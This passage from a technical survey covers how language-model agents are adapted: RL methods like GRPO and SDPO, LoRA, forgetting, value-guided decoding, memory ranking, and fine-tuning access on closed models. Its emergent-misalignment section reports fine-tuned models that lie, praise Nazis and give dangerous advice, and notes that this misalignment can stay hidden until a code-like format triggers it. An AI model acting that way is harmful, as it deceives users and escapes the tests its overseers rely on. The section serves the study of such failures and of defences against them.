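The original form of GRPO uses the last column. Mirtaheri and colleagues, who sample 16 attempts at a time, use the plain advantage. Both updates have the same form as the advisor's, but they change the agent's own weights θ. If a developer takes several steps on the same attempts, GRPO also limits how far each step can move a token's probability from its value when it was sampled.

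The second attempt contains a wrong rule, but GRPO still reinforces the attempt slightly because its reward was above average. GRPO gives every token in an attempt the same advantage, so if the fourth attempt began by sensibly checking the price column, the update would discourage that step as much as the misspelling. When all four attempts earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them.

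Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, introduced SDPO to make use of the text that a grader returns. After an attempt y, the training software runs the same model on it a second time, now with feedback f in the context. The feedback can be an error message or a successful attempt from the same group. With this extra information the model serves as a teacher, and SDPO trains the model without the feedback (the student) to match its predictions:

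L(θ) = Σ_t KL( π_θ(· | x, y₁ … y_{t−1}) ‖ π_θ(· | x, f, y₁ … y_{t−1}) )

KL divergence, defined as KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p log(p/q), is zero when two distributions are the same and increases as they diverge. The update changes only the student's distribution. The teacher generates no new text, so the only extra computation is one more pass over existing text.

In the retailer example, the student gave `50` a probability of 0.60. With a successful repair in its context, the teacher might give `50` a probability of 0.05. SDPO's advantage for a token is the logarithm of the teacher's probability divided by the student's, so `50` gets −2.5. If the teacher gives `5000` a probability of 0.80 where the student gave 0.02, the advantage is +3.7. Tokens on which the two agree, such as `SELECT`, get about zero. ACE would turn the same feedback into a bullet in a playbook, while SDPO uses it once and stores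 the result in the weights.

Hübotter and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on programming problems and reached 48.8% with SDPO and 41.2% with GRPO. SDPO matched GRPO's final score with a quarter of the attempts. Part of the gain came from the feedback itself, since SDPO still beat GRPO when they averaged its advantages over each attempt, which made its training signal no more detailed than GRPO's.

SDPO depends on the model's ability to learn from its context. It did worse than GRPO on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a much smaller model. The teacher also needs to change slowly. When it copied the student's weights at every step, training eventually diverged and accuracy peaked at 36.1%, compared with 50.6% when the teacher stayed close to its starting point.

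### LoRA and when it matches full fine-tuning

LoRA keeps each chosen weight matrix W fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices:

W′ = W + BA

If W is a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and the rank is 32, B is 4,096 by 32 and A is 32 by 4,096. Each holds 131,072 numbers, so LoRA trains 262,144 parameters, or 1.6% of the 16,777,216 that full fine-tuning would train. The product BA has the same shape as W, but it can change the matrix's output in only 32 independent directions. Most implementations also multiply BA by a constant. B starts at zero, so the model behaves exactly as before until the first update.

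Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, which the AI company published in September 2025, compares the two methods across Llama and Qwen models, with ranks from 1 to 512. On instruction and reasoning datasets of ordinary size, LoRA learned as much from each example as full fine-tuning did and reached the same loss. Two conditions had to hold:

- LoRA had to cover all the layers, above all the large feed-forward layers that hold most of the weights. Many earlier projects had applied it only to attention, the part that relates tokens to each other. Attention-only LoRA did worse even with the same number of trained parameters.
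- The adapter had to have enough capacity for the data. When the dataset was too big for the rank, learning slowed.

LoRA also needed a learning rate about ten times that of full fine-tuning, so comparing them at the same rate will probably be unfair to one of them. Large batches hurt LoRA's performance more than full fine-tuning's, and a higher rank didn't help.

For reinforcement learning, even rank 1 was enough. Thinking Machines attributes this to how little information the rewards provide. A pass-or-fail reward carries at most one bit per attempt, so 10,000 problems with 32 attempts each supply at most 320,000 bits, while a rank-1 adapter for Llama-3.1-8B has about 3 million parameters. This argument applies to methods like GRPO that learn from a single reward per attempt. SDPO extracts far more information from each attempt, so the calculation doesn't show that rank 1 would be enough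 for it.

LoRA falls behind full fine-tuning on much larger datasets. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Frankle, Gonzalez Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) compared the two methods on programming and mathematics, using either about 100,000 question-and-answer pairs or about 20 billion tokens of plain text. Overall, LoRA learned less than full fine-tuning but also forgot less of what the model already knew. Thinking Machines agrees that LoRA learns less when the dataset exceeds the adapter's capacity.

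*Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal, 2026) suggests that the trade-off also appears with small collections of documents. Padmanabhan and colleagues trained models on 5,000 invented news passages and on about 3,200 biomedical documents. LoRA often reduced forgetting, but the models also learned less of the new material. Thinking Machines measured loss on instruction and reasoning data, whereas Padmanabhan and colleagues asked questions about new facts, so the two results don't directly contradict each other. A developer who wants an adapter to memorise a company's documents should probably test that directly.

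### Between text and weights

Some methods, such as soft prompts, adapt the agent without changing its original weights or using text. A language model first replaces each token with a vector, a list of perhaps 4,096 numbers. A written prompt can use only the vectors for tokens in the model's vocabulary. A soft prompt is a short sequence of vectors that training can set to any values. The gradient passes back through the frozen model, but training changes only these vectors. At 4,096 numbers each, a soft prompt of twenty vectors would have 81,920 trainable numbers.

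Prefix tuning makes a similar change in every layer of the model. Each layer's attention stores a key vector and a value vector for every earlier token, which later tokens use to look up information. Prefix tuning trains these vectors for a few imaginary tokens. With 20 imaginary tokens in a 32-layer model with full-width keys and values, it trains about 5.2 million numbers.

Both methods put learned vectors where a prompt would go, but under the definition used here they are adapters, not textual adaptation. The vectors usually don't correspond to words, so people can't read or edit them as instructions. Training them requires gradients, and using them requires an interface that accepts vectors. A section below covers the mathematical side of how much a prefix can change a frozen model's behaviour.

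Cartridges are trained sets of keys and values that replace a long document. The model answers with the document in its context, and training adjusts a much smaller cache until the model gives similar answers without the document. A cartridge is also an adapter, because the agent reads only these vectors and not the document. A developer could compress the retailer's full database manual into a cartridge, but would have to train a new one after the migration, because the cartridge has no line of text where the old column name could be changed.

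*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compares eight methods on Qwen3-8B and finds that Cartridges, a method for compressing documents, did little to help the model learn new tasks. However, the tests covered skills such as tool use and financial questions, where compressing documents had no obvious advantage.

Text-to-LoRA and Doc-to-LoRA are harder to classify because their input is text. Text-to-LoRA trains a separate network that takes a task description and outputs the matrices A and B for a LoRA adapter. Doc-to-LoRA does the same with a document, so that the main model can answer questions about the document without having it in the context. Once the generating network is trained, making a new adapter takes no gradient steps.

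Methods that generate an adapter from a description or a document belong with adapters, because the agent's own model never reads the text. Its behaviour changes because someone has loaded new parameters. This is true even though a person can edit the text and generate the adapter again. The retailer could correct "prices are in cents" to "electronics prices are in cents" and get a new adapter quickly, but would have to test whether the generating network had turned the correction into the right behaviour.

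### Why reinforcement learning tends to forget less

Training a model on one task, such as writing SQL, can make it worse at unrelated work. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, measured this effect in Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, which they trained separately on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool calls. For each subject, they trained dozens of models with supervised fine-tuning and with GRPO, using different settings, and compared the best combinations of new-task performance and earlier abilities. They tested earlier abilities on six benchmarks of general knowledge, reasoning, instruction-following and coding. With GRPO, scores on these benchmarks stayed almost level as the model learned the new task. Supervised fine-tuning reached similar scores on the new task but reduced the benchmark scores much more, especially when the new task was mathematics.

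They then looked for a quantity that would predict the loss. The best predictor was the KL divergence between the original model π₀ and the tuned model π, measured on the new task:

E_x[ KL( π₀(· | x) ‖ π(· | x) ) ]

In a toy experiment with a small image classifier, this explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, for both supervised and reinforcement learning, while measures of how far the weights had moved explained at most 58%. In the language models, this explained 71%.

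Two tuned models can be equally good at writing the retailer's query but at different distances from the original model. Suppose the original writes `price < 5000` with probability 0.4, `price / 100 < 50` with probability 0.1, and something wrong with probability 0.5. The first two are both correct, since these prices are whole cents. Reinforcement learning raises the probability of whatever succeeds, so in the ideal case the two correct forms end at 0.8 and 0.2, and the divergence KL(π ‖ π₀) is log 2, or 0.69. If the model is instead tuned on supervised examples written by a contractor who always divides by 100, it learns that style as well. It also passes every test, but it puts all its probability on the second form, so the divergence is log 10, or 2.3.

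Shenfeld and colleagues proved that, under simplifying assumptions, policy-gradient training converges to the successful policy with the smallest KL(π ‖ π₀). The reverse divergence, KL(π₀ ‖ π), predicted forgetting best, but KL(π ‖ π₀) did almost as well in the toy experiment, at 93%.

The paper's other experiments support the explanation. A model trained only on its own correct answers, with no penalty for wrong ones, kept its old skills about as well as one trained with GRPO. A model that learned from both right and wrong answers written by other models lost old skills much as it would under supervised fine-tuning. In the toy task, supervised labels chosen to minimise the divergence caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. A developer who prefers supervised training can therefore reduce forgetting by having the model write several repairs and training it on the correct ones.

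In theory, whether reinforcement learning forgets less than supervised training depends on the assumptions. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) shows in a simplified model that supervised training can forget less if the starting policy has a single mode, or cluster of likely behaviour. Reinforcement learning forgets less when there are several modes, which is probably closer to a real language model. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) derives a similar advantage for reinforcement learning with a KL term, but its target distribution already includes the old behaviour, so some of the protection is assumed. It also shows that mixing a fraction λ of old examples into supervised training makes the ideal solution keep a share λ of the old behaviour.

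Staying close to the original model is harder when the training data consists of documents and provides no reward. In experiments by Padmanabhan and colleagues, ordinary fine-tuning lowered Qwen2.5-7B's scores by nearly 15 points on instruction-following and over 25 on mathematics. Adding a KL penalty barely helped. The skills that declined most were those the model had gained in later training. This matters for agents, which rely on following instructions and using exact formats. Their method splits each document, lets a teacher copy of the model read the first part, and trains the student, which does not see that part, to match the teacher's predictions for the next sentence. It kept both drops below 5 points and also taught the new material better.

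Research on SDPO is the main challenge to the idea that learning from a model's own attempts prevents forgetting. Hübotter and colleagues found earlier that training on programming lowered the average score on other tests from 43.5 to 42.4 with SDPO and to 41.8 with GRPO. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained on more subjects in *Denser ≠ Better*. After mathematics training, SDPO with a fixed teacher raised the AIME competition score from 32.7% to 56.4%, while GRPO reached 44.7%. But SDPO also lowered a logic score from 81.6% to 74.5%, while GRPO lowered it by less than a point. Over a sequence of subjects, SDPO caused much more forgetting than GRPO, and one version of SDPO collapsed.

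The two papers agree more than this suggests. When Wang and colleagues trained on programming alone, SDPO with a fixed teacher lowered two of ten benchmark scores and GRPO lowered four. The results seem to depend more on the subject and the number of training stages than on a general advantage of either method.

Wang and colleagues also proved why SDPO can drift. Among all policies with a given success rate, one is closest to the original model in KL divergence. SDPO's target is at least as far from the original model, and the extra distance equals the expected sum, over all tokens, of the divergence between the teacher's prediction and that closest policy's. SDPO trains the student on its own attempts, but towards the teacher's predictions. If the successful repair in the teacher's context happens to divide by 100, for example, the teacher will favour division, and SDPO will train the student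 towards it. GRPO would reward a successful answer equally with or without division.

### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning can also change behaviour that skill benchmarks don't cover. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment that revealed emergent misalignment in 2025. Researchers trained GPT-4o to answer ordinary coding requests with insecure code, without any warning. The model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. Training on secure code had no such effect on the standard questions. Neither did training on the same insecure code when the users in the data asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching, so the apparent intention behind the code made a difference.

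The size of the effect varies with the model and the data. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, trained Qwen2.5-7B with rank-32 LoRA on four sets of subtly harmful answers. The share of misaligned answers to general questions rose from 0.1% to 4% after training on code, 20% on medical advice, 25% on legal advice and 26% on security advice. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), the share for Llama-3.3-70B rose from 0% to 40.7% after training on risky financial advice. Kaczér and colleagues also cite earlier work that produced the effect with rank-1 LoRA in only a few layers, so using a small adapter does not prevent it.

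Researchers have not settled on an explanation for emergent misalignment. Kaczér and colleagues cite evidence that making a model generally misaligned takes a smaller change to its weights than making it misaligned on only one subject. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that misalignment appears unevenly across questions, and that the model's internal activity before fine-tuning partly predicts where.

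Kaczér and colleagues compared defences that a company could apply during training. A KL penalty, which penalises moving away from the original model, cut misaligned answers by 90% to 92% on each dataset. It did no harm when the task was answering questions in Faroese, but it stopped the model from learning arithmetic with the meanings of the operators swapped. The penalty can evidently keep a model from learning something that contradicts its existing behaviour. The retailer's model might have the same trouble learning a column whose name suggests the opposite of its contents.

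Adding a vector for "evil" behaviour to the model's internal activity during training, to reduce the pressure on the weights to shift in that direction, cut misalignment by 97% on average. But with GRPO, the same method prevented the model from improving at mathematics. The best all-round defence was to mix in 5% ordinary, safe examples, chosen because misaligned models assigned them much lower probability than the aligned model did. This cut misalignment by 94% and still let the model learn its task.

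Text in the context during training can also change what the weights learn. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) adds a system prompt such as "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the harmful training examples and removes it after training. Because the prompt already accounts for the bad behaviour, training is less likely to make the model bad in general. Kaczér and colleagues found only a modest benefit in their 7B model, but *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) calls it the leading defence.

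Several of these defences can hide the problem from ordinary tests. Dubiński and colleagues mixed insecure code with harmless conversations and trained GPT-4o on the result. Even when 90% of the examples were insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to standard questions less than 0.4% of the time. When a system prompt told it to format its answers as a Python string, the rate was 25%. With only 20% insecure code, the rate under that prompt was still 22%. Further training on 10,000 harmless examples worked better, reducing the rate under the same prompt to 0.4%.

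Inoculation had a similar weakness. Restoring the training prompt brought the misalignment back, and so did harmless prompts such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI." Training GPT-4.1 on answers it had written itself reduced the misalignment rate under the training prompt from about 22% to 12%.

Newer defences have also reduced the problem without removing it. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) adds a training stage before the risky fine-tuning. This lowered misalignment outside the training subject from 41% to 17%, though ordinary inoculation lowered it about as much. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) mixes in examples of the model reporting on itself, which worked better than harmless examples or inoculation alone. Combining these self-reports with inoculation also reduced hidden misalignment that appears only under certain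 conditions.

The retailer is unlikely to train on deliberately malicious code, but its log of past repairs could contain insecure queries, such as ones that paste a user's text directly into SQL. If those examples did cause misalignment, it might not appear in answers to chat questions, because a code-like format served as a trigger in these experiments. The agent normally works in that format, so a developer would need to test the tuned agent there too.

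## Learning values to choose among a fixed model's outputs

A scorer like GradeSQL's picks the best of several finished queries without changing the agent's weights. A harness can also use learned values earlier, to choose each step or token, or to decide which memories the agent reads.

### What a value function estimates

Let the state s be the agent's full context at a given step, including the database's replies so far. Let R be the reward at the end of the rollout. Two value functions predict R:

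V(s) = E[R | s]

Q(s, a) = E[R | s, a]

V(s) is the average reward if the agent carries on from s as usual. Q(s, a) is the average if it takes action a next and then carries on as usual. When the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, both are probabilities of success.

A developer can train a scorer to predict these numbers from logged rollouts. In Monte Carlo learning, the target for every step is the rollout's final reward. This makes the targets noisy, because a sensible check of the price column gets a target of 0 if a later step fails. (GRPO, which has no value function, has the same problem.) Temporal-difference learning uses the value of the state that the action led to:

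target for Q(s, a) = r + V(s′)

where r is any reward received at that step and s′ is the next state. If other rollouts usually succeeded after the agent had seen the prices, V(s′) might be 0.8, and the check gets credit for that. The drawback is that V(s′) is also an estimate, so errors can spread from one state to another.

In *Digi-Q*, Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2025) compared temporal-difference and Monte Carlo methods for learning Q, using an agent that shops on the web through an Android phone. They learned Q from 1,296 logged rollouts, then trained the agent to imitate whichever of 16 candidate actions had the highest Q. The agent completed 58.0% of test tasks with temporal-difference values and 37.5% with Monte Carlo values, compared with 25.0% for the agent that produced the logs. Although the final agent was not frozen, the comparison still shows that temporal-difference values ranked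 actions better.

A scorer can also learn to base its scores on the situation alone, regardless of the action. This happened when Bai and colleagues built the scorer on an off-the-shelf vision-language model, and the success rate fell to 31.9%. They avoided the problem by first training that model to predict whether an action would visibly change the screen.

### From values to a steered policy

The harness could always take the action with the highest Q. But Q is only an estimate, and it is probably least reliable for actions that the model rarely takes. A common compromise is to reward high values while penalising distance from the original model π_0:

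maximise over π: Σ_a π(a | s) Q(s, a) − β KL( π(· | s) ‖ π_0(· | s) )

The constant β sets how costly it is to move away from π_0. To find the best π, define

π*(a | s) = π_0(a | s) exp(Q(s, a)/β) / Z(s)

where Z(s) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives Q(s, a) = β log(π*(a | s)/π_0(a | s)) + β log Z(s). When we substitute this into the objective, the π_0 terms cancel and leave

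β log Z(s) − β KL( π(· | s) ‖ π*(· | s) )

The first term doesn't depend on π, and a KL divergence is never negative. The objective is therefore highest when the divergence is zero, which is when π = π*.

Suppose the retailer's agent has just seen a near-empty result for electronics under $50. With β = 0.25, steering changes its next action like this:

| Next action | π_0 | Q | exp(Q/β) | π* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
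| Change the category filter and try again | 0.70 | 0.2 | 2.2 | 0.16 |
| Look at a few electronics prices | 0.25 | 0.8 | 24.5 | 0.64 |
| Look at prices in every category | 0.05 | 0.9 | 36.6 | 0.19 |

The average value of the next action rises from 0.385 to 0.72. The third action has the highest value, but the second becomes the most likely because the model already proposed it five times as often as the third. A smaller β would favour the third action, and a very large β would leave the model's behaviour almost unchanged.

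This treats the choice as a single decision. If the harness also steers later steps, the values should take that into account. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Q♯*, show that when each action has a fixed result and the reward comes only at the end, the exact value to use is

Q*(s, a) = β log E[exp(R/β) | s, a]

with the average taken over the original model's rollouts. If the values in the table are chances of success, this formula raises them to about 0.62, 0.95 and 0.97, and the steered probabilities become 0.38, 0.51 and 0.11. The exact policy moves less from π_0, because a poor first step does less damage when later steering can rescue the rollout.

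### Reweighting tokens

If each action is a single token, the harness can apply the formula as the model writes. This requires the model's next-token probabilities, which not every provider supplies. *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (2023) steered a model this way by training a scorer for unfinished outputs. *Value Augmented Sampling for Language Model Alignment and Personalization* (Han, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2024) developed a similar method at about the same time. It scores only the most likely tokens at each step because scoring the whole vocabulary would be too slow. Both methods use the simpler Q, so they don't in general reach the exact optimum that Zhou, Wang and colleagues derive.

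Han and colleagues tested their method on GPT-3.5, a closed model, by having it write calls to a home search tool. They collected its responses to 8,000 queries and trained a 1-billion-parameter scorer on which responses succeeded. For each token, OpenAI's API returned the five most likely options with their probabilities, and the harness chose the one with the best combined score.

| Prompt | GPT-3.5 alone | With learned values |
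|---|---|---|
| Description of the tool | 17.4% | 27.9% |
| Description and one worked example | 62.8% | 84.5% |

One worked example in the context raised success by 45 points, while the learned values alone raised it by 10.5. The values added twice as much when the context included the example as they did alone. This fits the formula, which multiplies the model's own probabilities and so works best when good outputs are already fairly likely.

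A developer can also adjust the steering without retraining the scorer. Han and colleagues changed the length of a model's answers by varying the steering strength, and combined several goals by adding the values for each goal.

### Ranking actions and whole attempts

Ranking finished text needs no token probabilities. Picking one of n complete answers, as GradeSQL does, is called best-of-n selection. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 0.2 and n = 5, this is 67%, which is the highest success rate any scorer can reach by choosing among the five attempts. The harness has to generate all five.

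Zainullina, Golubev and colleagues (2025), in *Guided Search Strategies in Non-Serializable Environments with Applications to Software Engineering Agents*, trained a scorer on 80,000 rollouts by agents fixing software bugs. They used it in two ways. Before each step, it ranked four candidate actions without running them, since the software environment can't reliably return to an earlier state. It also ranked five complete attempts and picked one. The table gives the share of 50 problems solved by GPT-4o and by a fine-tuned Qwen model, with both models held fixed during the test:

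| Selection | GPT-4o | Tuned Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.0% | 22.8% |
| Best of four actions at each step | 29.2% | 32.4% |
| Best of five attempts | 34.0% | 32.3% |
| Both | 40.0% | 40.0% |

The scorer was not trained on any GPT-4o rollouts, so a value function can be useful for an agent other than the one that produced its training data. The GPT-4o figures for ranking whole attempts have no error estimates, and with only 50 problems they could easily be several points off. *Enhancing Decision-Making for LLM Agents via Step-Level Q-Value Models* (2024) also used a separate model to pick each action, which roughly doubled a small model's performance on WebShop, a simulated online shop.

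The scorer can improve the agent's choices without being very accurate. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested one on ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks, in *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next*. At each step, a fixed agent proposed four actions, the harness tried each in a copy of the game, and the scorer valued the results. Using these values to choose, the agent succeeded in 70.4% of games, compared with 56.9% when it took the majority choice. Yet the scorer ordered only 57% of action pairs correctly, judged by the team's estimates of each action's true success rate.

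Most of the scorer's mistakes were probably on pairs of actions with nearly equal values, where a wrong choice makes little difference. Its accuracy was 71% on the quarter of pairs with the largest gaps in value. In 12 pairs, one action had succeeded in all three test continuations and the other in none, and the scorer ordered 11 of those correctly. The agent also did well without a copy of the game, with a success rate of 66.4% when a trained model predicted the result of each action.

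Adding candidates eventually stops helping. Zainullina and colleagues found that gains from ranking actions levelled off at eight candidates. Their scorer also rated failed rollouts higher when it had guided the choice of actions, because selection favours actions that the scorer overrates. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) proves that best-of-n can fall short of the best policy by at least about 0.17ε√n, where ε measures the scorer's error. In such cases, quadrupling the number of samples doubles this minimum shortfall.

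### Choosing which memories to show

A harness can also assign values to stored memories and use those values to choose which memories enter the context. This requires only text access to the model and one rollout per task.

*Memento* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) did this for an agent that researches questions on the web, with GPT-4.1 as its planner. (Memento predates the Memento-Skills system mentioned earlier.) The harness stores each past task with its plan and outcome. A small network learns Q(s, c), the chance that showing the planner past case c leads to success on task s. The harness then shows the planner the cases with the highest values.

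The learned values made little difference. After five passes over the tasks, accuracy was 85.4% when the harness used them to pick cases, 84.9% when it picked the most similar cases and 84.5% with no cases. The version without cases improved by almost 6 points over those passes, so most of the improvement can't have come from the stored cases. In a separate comparison, stored cases raised the score from 72.2% to 80.4%, which suggests that having relevant cases matters more than learning how to rank them.

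Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MemRL*, found a larger benefit. Their harness first finds memories of similar tasks, then ranks them by a mixture of similarity and learned value. After the rollout, it updates the value of every memory it used:

Q ← Q + α(r − Q)

If α = 0.2 and a memory's value is 0.5, a success with r = 1 raises the value to 0.6. If the harness then shows the same memory for a query about books and the repair fails with r = 0, the value drops to 0.48. All the memories in the context receive the same reward, so an irrelevant memory's value can rise because a useful one was in the same context.

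After ten passes over five benchmarks, MemRL had an average success rate of 77.2%. MemP, a memory system without learned values, averaged 73.6%, and retrieval by similarity averaged 67.9%. An agent without memory averaged 63.1%. On the database tasks, which are closest to the retailer's work, MemRL and MemP tied at 96.0%. On new database tasks, MemRL reached 94.2% and MemP 92.8%, compared with 84.1% without memory. For the retailer, keeping a memory would probably matter much more than learning values for it.

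### What the frozen model doesn't propose

A value function can only promote outputs that the frozen model already generates. The formula multiplies by π_0, so an action with zero probability stays at zero. Language models rarely give an output a probability of exactly zero, but very unlikely outputs still almost never appear in practice. With values between 0 and 1 and β = 0.25, steering can multiply a probability by at most e⁴, or about 55. A repair that the model generates once in a million samples would still appear less than once in 18,000. Best-of-n has the same problem, since even a million samples would miss that repair 37% of the time.

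Using learned values to choose among a model's outputs can work very well when the right option is common. Zhou, Wang and colleagues tested this on a puzzle in which a model must find the path from the centre of a star-shaped graph to a given endpoint. The model had learned to pick its first step at random, so with d paths it was right about 1/d of the time. Guiding it with learned values brought its accuracy close to perfect. REINFORCE and RPO, two methods that train the model's own weights, never exceeded 1/d.

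The harness can ease this limit by drawing more samples. In the MemRL experiments, agents without memory solved 63.1% of tasks in one attempt and 74.3% at least once in ten attempts. To reach a 74.3% success rate, the harness would need a scorer that always recognised a correct attempt.

Choosing at every step extends the range further. If a repair takes ten steps and the model gets each one right half the time, it completes the repair in about 0.1% of attempts. If a perfect scorer picks from four candidates at each step, that rises to 52%. Zainullina and colleagues saw a milder version of this effect when ranking actions let their agent solve some problems it had consistently failed. But the gap between guided and unguided agents narrowed as the number of attempts grew. They suggest that both might eventually find the same solutions, in which case ranking would find the model's rare successes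 sooner without adding new ones.

Another reply, supported by good evidence, is that better context changes what the model proposes. With MemRL, agents solved 79.8% of tasks at least once in ten passes, compared with 74.3% for ten independent attempts. The comparison isn't quite fair, because MemRL receives feedback between passes. A version that learned only from its own attempts at the same task reached 76.1%, so memories from other tasks seem to account for most of the gain. Context can also narrow what the model proposes. With retrieval by similarity, agents solved only 69.9% of tasks in ten passes, fewer than without any memory.

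This second reply is right about context, but it doesn't remove the limit on values. MemRL's learned values only choose among stored memories, while the text of those memories leads the model to new proposals. Suppose the retailer marks returned orders with the code `K7`, but the agent can't read an explanation of it anywhere. The model is unlikely to guess the code, and a scorer can only score each wrong guess low. A one-line note explaining the code lets the model write the correct condition on its next attempt.

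A scorer can capture patterns that are hard to describe in a note. Once trained on thousands of repairs, it may give the highest score to whichever of several plausible five-table joins usually passes the tests, even if nobody can state the rule.

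## Which methods work with closed models, and how long the result lasts

A scorer that ranks finished queries works with any model because it needs only the text of the queries. Other methods need more from the company that runs the model, and some need the model's weights. The retailer also has to plan for the company to withdraw the model, which often happens about one to two years after release.

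### Four levels of access

Each level of access makes further methods possible:

| Access | What it adds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Text in, text out | Prompt optimisation, replay, playbooks, trained advisors, ranking of finished attempts | Any model sold through an API |
| Token probabilities | Steering each token by learned values | GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 |
| Tuning run by the provider | Supervised training and sometimes reinforcement learning, on the provider's terms | Amazon's Nova models |
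| Full weights | Soft prompts, prefix tuning, Cartridges, SDPO and any other kind of training | Llama and Qwen models |

A developer needs only text access to a closed model to train an advisor for it, since only the advisor's weights change. But the developer can't train the closed model to use the advisor differently, for example to ask for advice more often. When Asawa and colleagues, who introduced Advisor Models, let frontier models decide when to ask, the models rarely did.

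Token probabilities are harder to get than they used to be. Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) note in *Surrogate Fidelity* that APIs at best return probabilities for only the most likely tokens, and that the Claude and GPT-5 families return none. The token steering that Han and colleagues applied to GPT-3.5 would therefore not work on those models. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 do return probabilities, but OpenAI will shut both down in January 2027.

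With provider-run tuning, the customer uploads examples, the provider trains the model, and the customer gets a new model name to call. The customer chooses the data but not the training method, so it could mix in safe examples to defend against emergent misalignment, but could add a KL penalty only if the provider offered one.

Developers who have a model's full weights don't face these limits. They don't need to own the training hardware either, because hosted services such as Thinking Machines' Tinker train open-weight models for customers.

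### Which providers still offer tuning

OpenAI opened GPT-4o to fine-tuning by all paying developers in August 2024. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning now available for GPT‑4o* (2024) gave an example close to the retailer's problem: a company called Distyl had tuned GPT-4o to translate questions into SQL and taken first place on BIRD-SQL, with 71.83% accuracy. In May 2026, OpenAI added a notice to the same page that it was winding the platform down. OpenAI has published these dates:

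- **7 May 2026:** organisations that had never run fine-tuning could no longer start.
- **2 July 2026:** organisations that had not used a tuned model in the previous 60 days lost the right to train new ones.
- **6 January 2027:** the remaining customers can no longer create training jobs.
- **14 January 2027:** GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini shut down, along with every tuned version of them.

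A customer who tunes GPT-4.1 on 5 January will therefore have nine days to use the result, unless OpenAI agrees to sell them dedicated capacity. OpenAI announced the shutdown on 14 October 2026, three months ahead, although its policy promises at least six months' notice for generally available models. It recommends GPT-6 Luna as the replacement for all four.

*OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning* (Sawers, 2026) quotes the email in which OpenAI gave developers its reason. Newer models such as GPT-5.5 follow instructions and formats much better, OpenAI wrote, and "Prompt-based approaches are now cheaper and faster", so fewer uses require fine-tuning. That is plausible, but OpenAI may itself have caused part of the decline in fine-tuning, because anyone who wanted a newer model already had to rely on prompts. In *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, a thread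 on OpenAI's developer forum, one customer points out that only GPT-4.1 variants were available for supervised tuning and only o4-mini for reinforcement learning.

The same customer asks whether the money spent on tuning is wasted once OpenAI retires the base model. In another thread, *What will happen to the fine tuned projects on Open AI portal*, a customer who creates characters with a tuned GPT-4.1 objects that prompts and retrieved documents don't produce a consistent personality. These are individual complaints without test results, but better instruction-following doesn't solve the second problem if the personality is hard to put into instructions.

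Microsoft, which hosts the same models, gives some customers more time. *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* (davevoutila, 2026), a Microsoft blog post, gives 31 March 2027 as the end date for tuned versions of GPT-4o. Tuned versions of GPT-4.1 can run for a year after Microsoft stops training them.

Sawers wrote in May 2026 that Google still offered tuning for Gemini through its Vertex AI service, and that Amazon offered it for Claude through Bedrock. However, AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* lists only one Claude model, Claude 3 Haiku, which dates from March 2024. Anthropic retired that model from its own API in April 2026, and AWS scheduled its removal from the last Bedrock regions for 13 and 27 November. Amazon's list also includes several of its own Nova models, which are closed, and Llama 3 models of various sizes. A company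 can still have a closed model tuned, but often not the one it would most like to use.

### A stronger closed model or a trainable open one

The retailer may have to choose between a strong closed model that it can steer only with text and a weaker open model that it can train. Asawa and colleagues' tests on translation from Kalamang offer a rough comparison. Training Qwen2.5 7B directly with reinforcement learning raised its score from 31.2 to 42.4. Keeping the model frozen and adding a small advisor achieved about 70% of that gain, with a score of 39.0. But GPT-5 scored 46.2 without training or advice, and 47.8 with an advisor.

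In this case, using a better model helped more than training a weaker one. The gap is probably wider than it would be today, because Qwen2.5 7B is a small model from 2024. Its score was also still rising when training stopped.

A more recent measure comes from Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess*. They gave nine models 559 chess puzzles with the same one-line instruction. Four of the newer models answered in about a dozen tokens, with no visible reasoning, so their scores are roughly comparable:

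| Model | Weights | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | Closed | 26.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Open | 14.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Closed | 11.6% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | Open | 8.5% |

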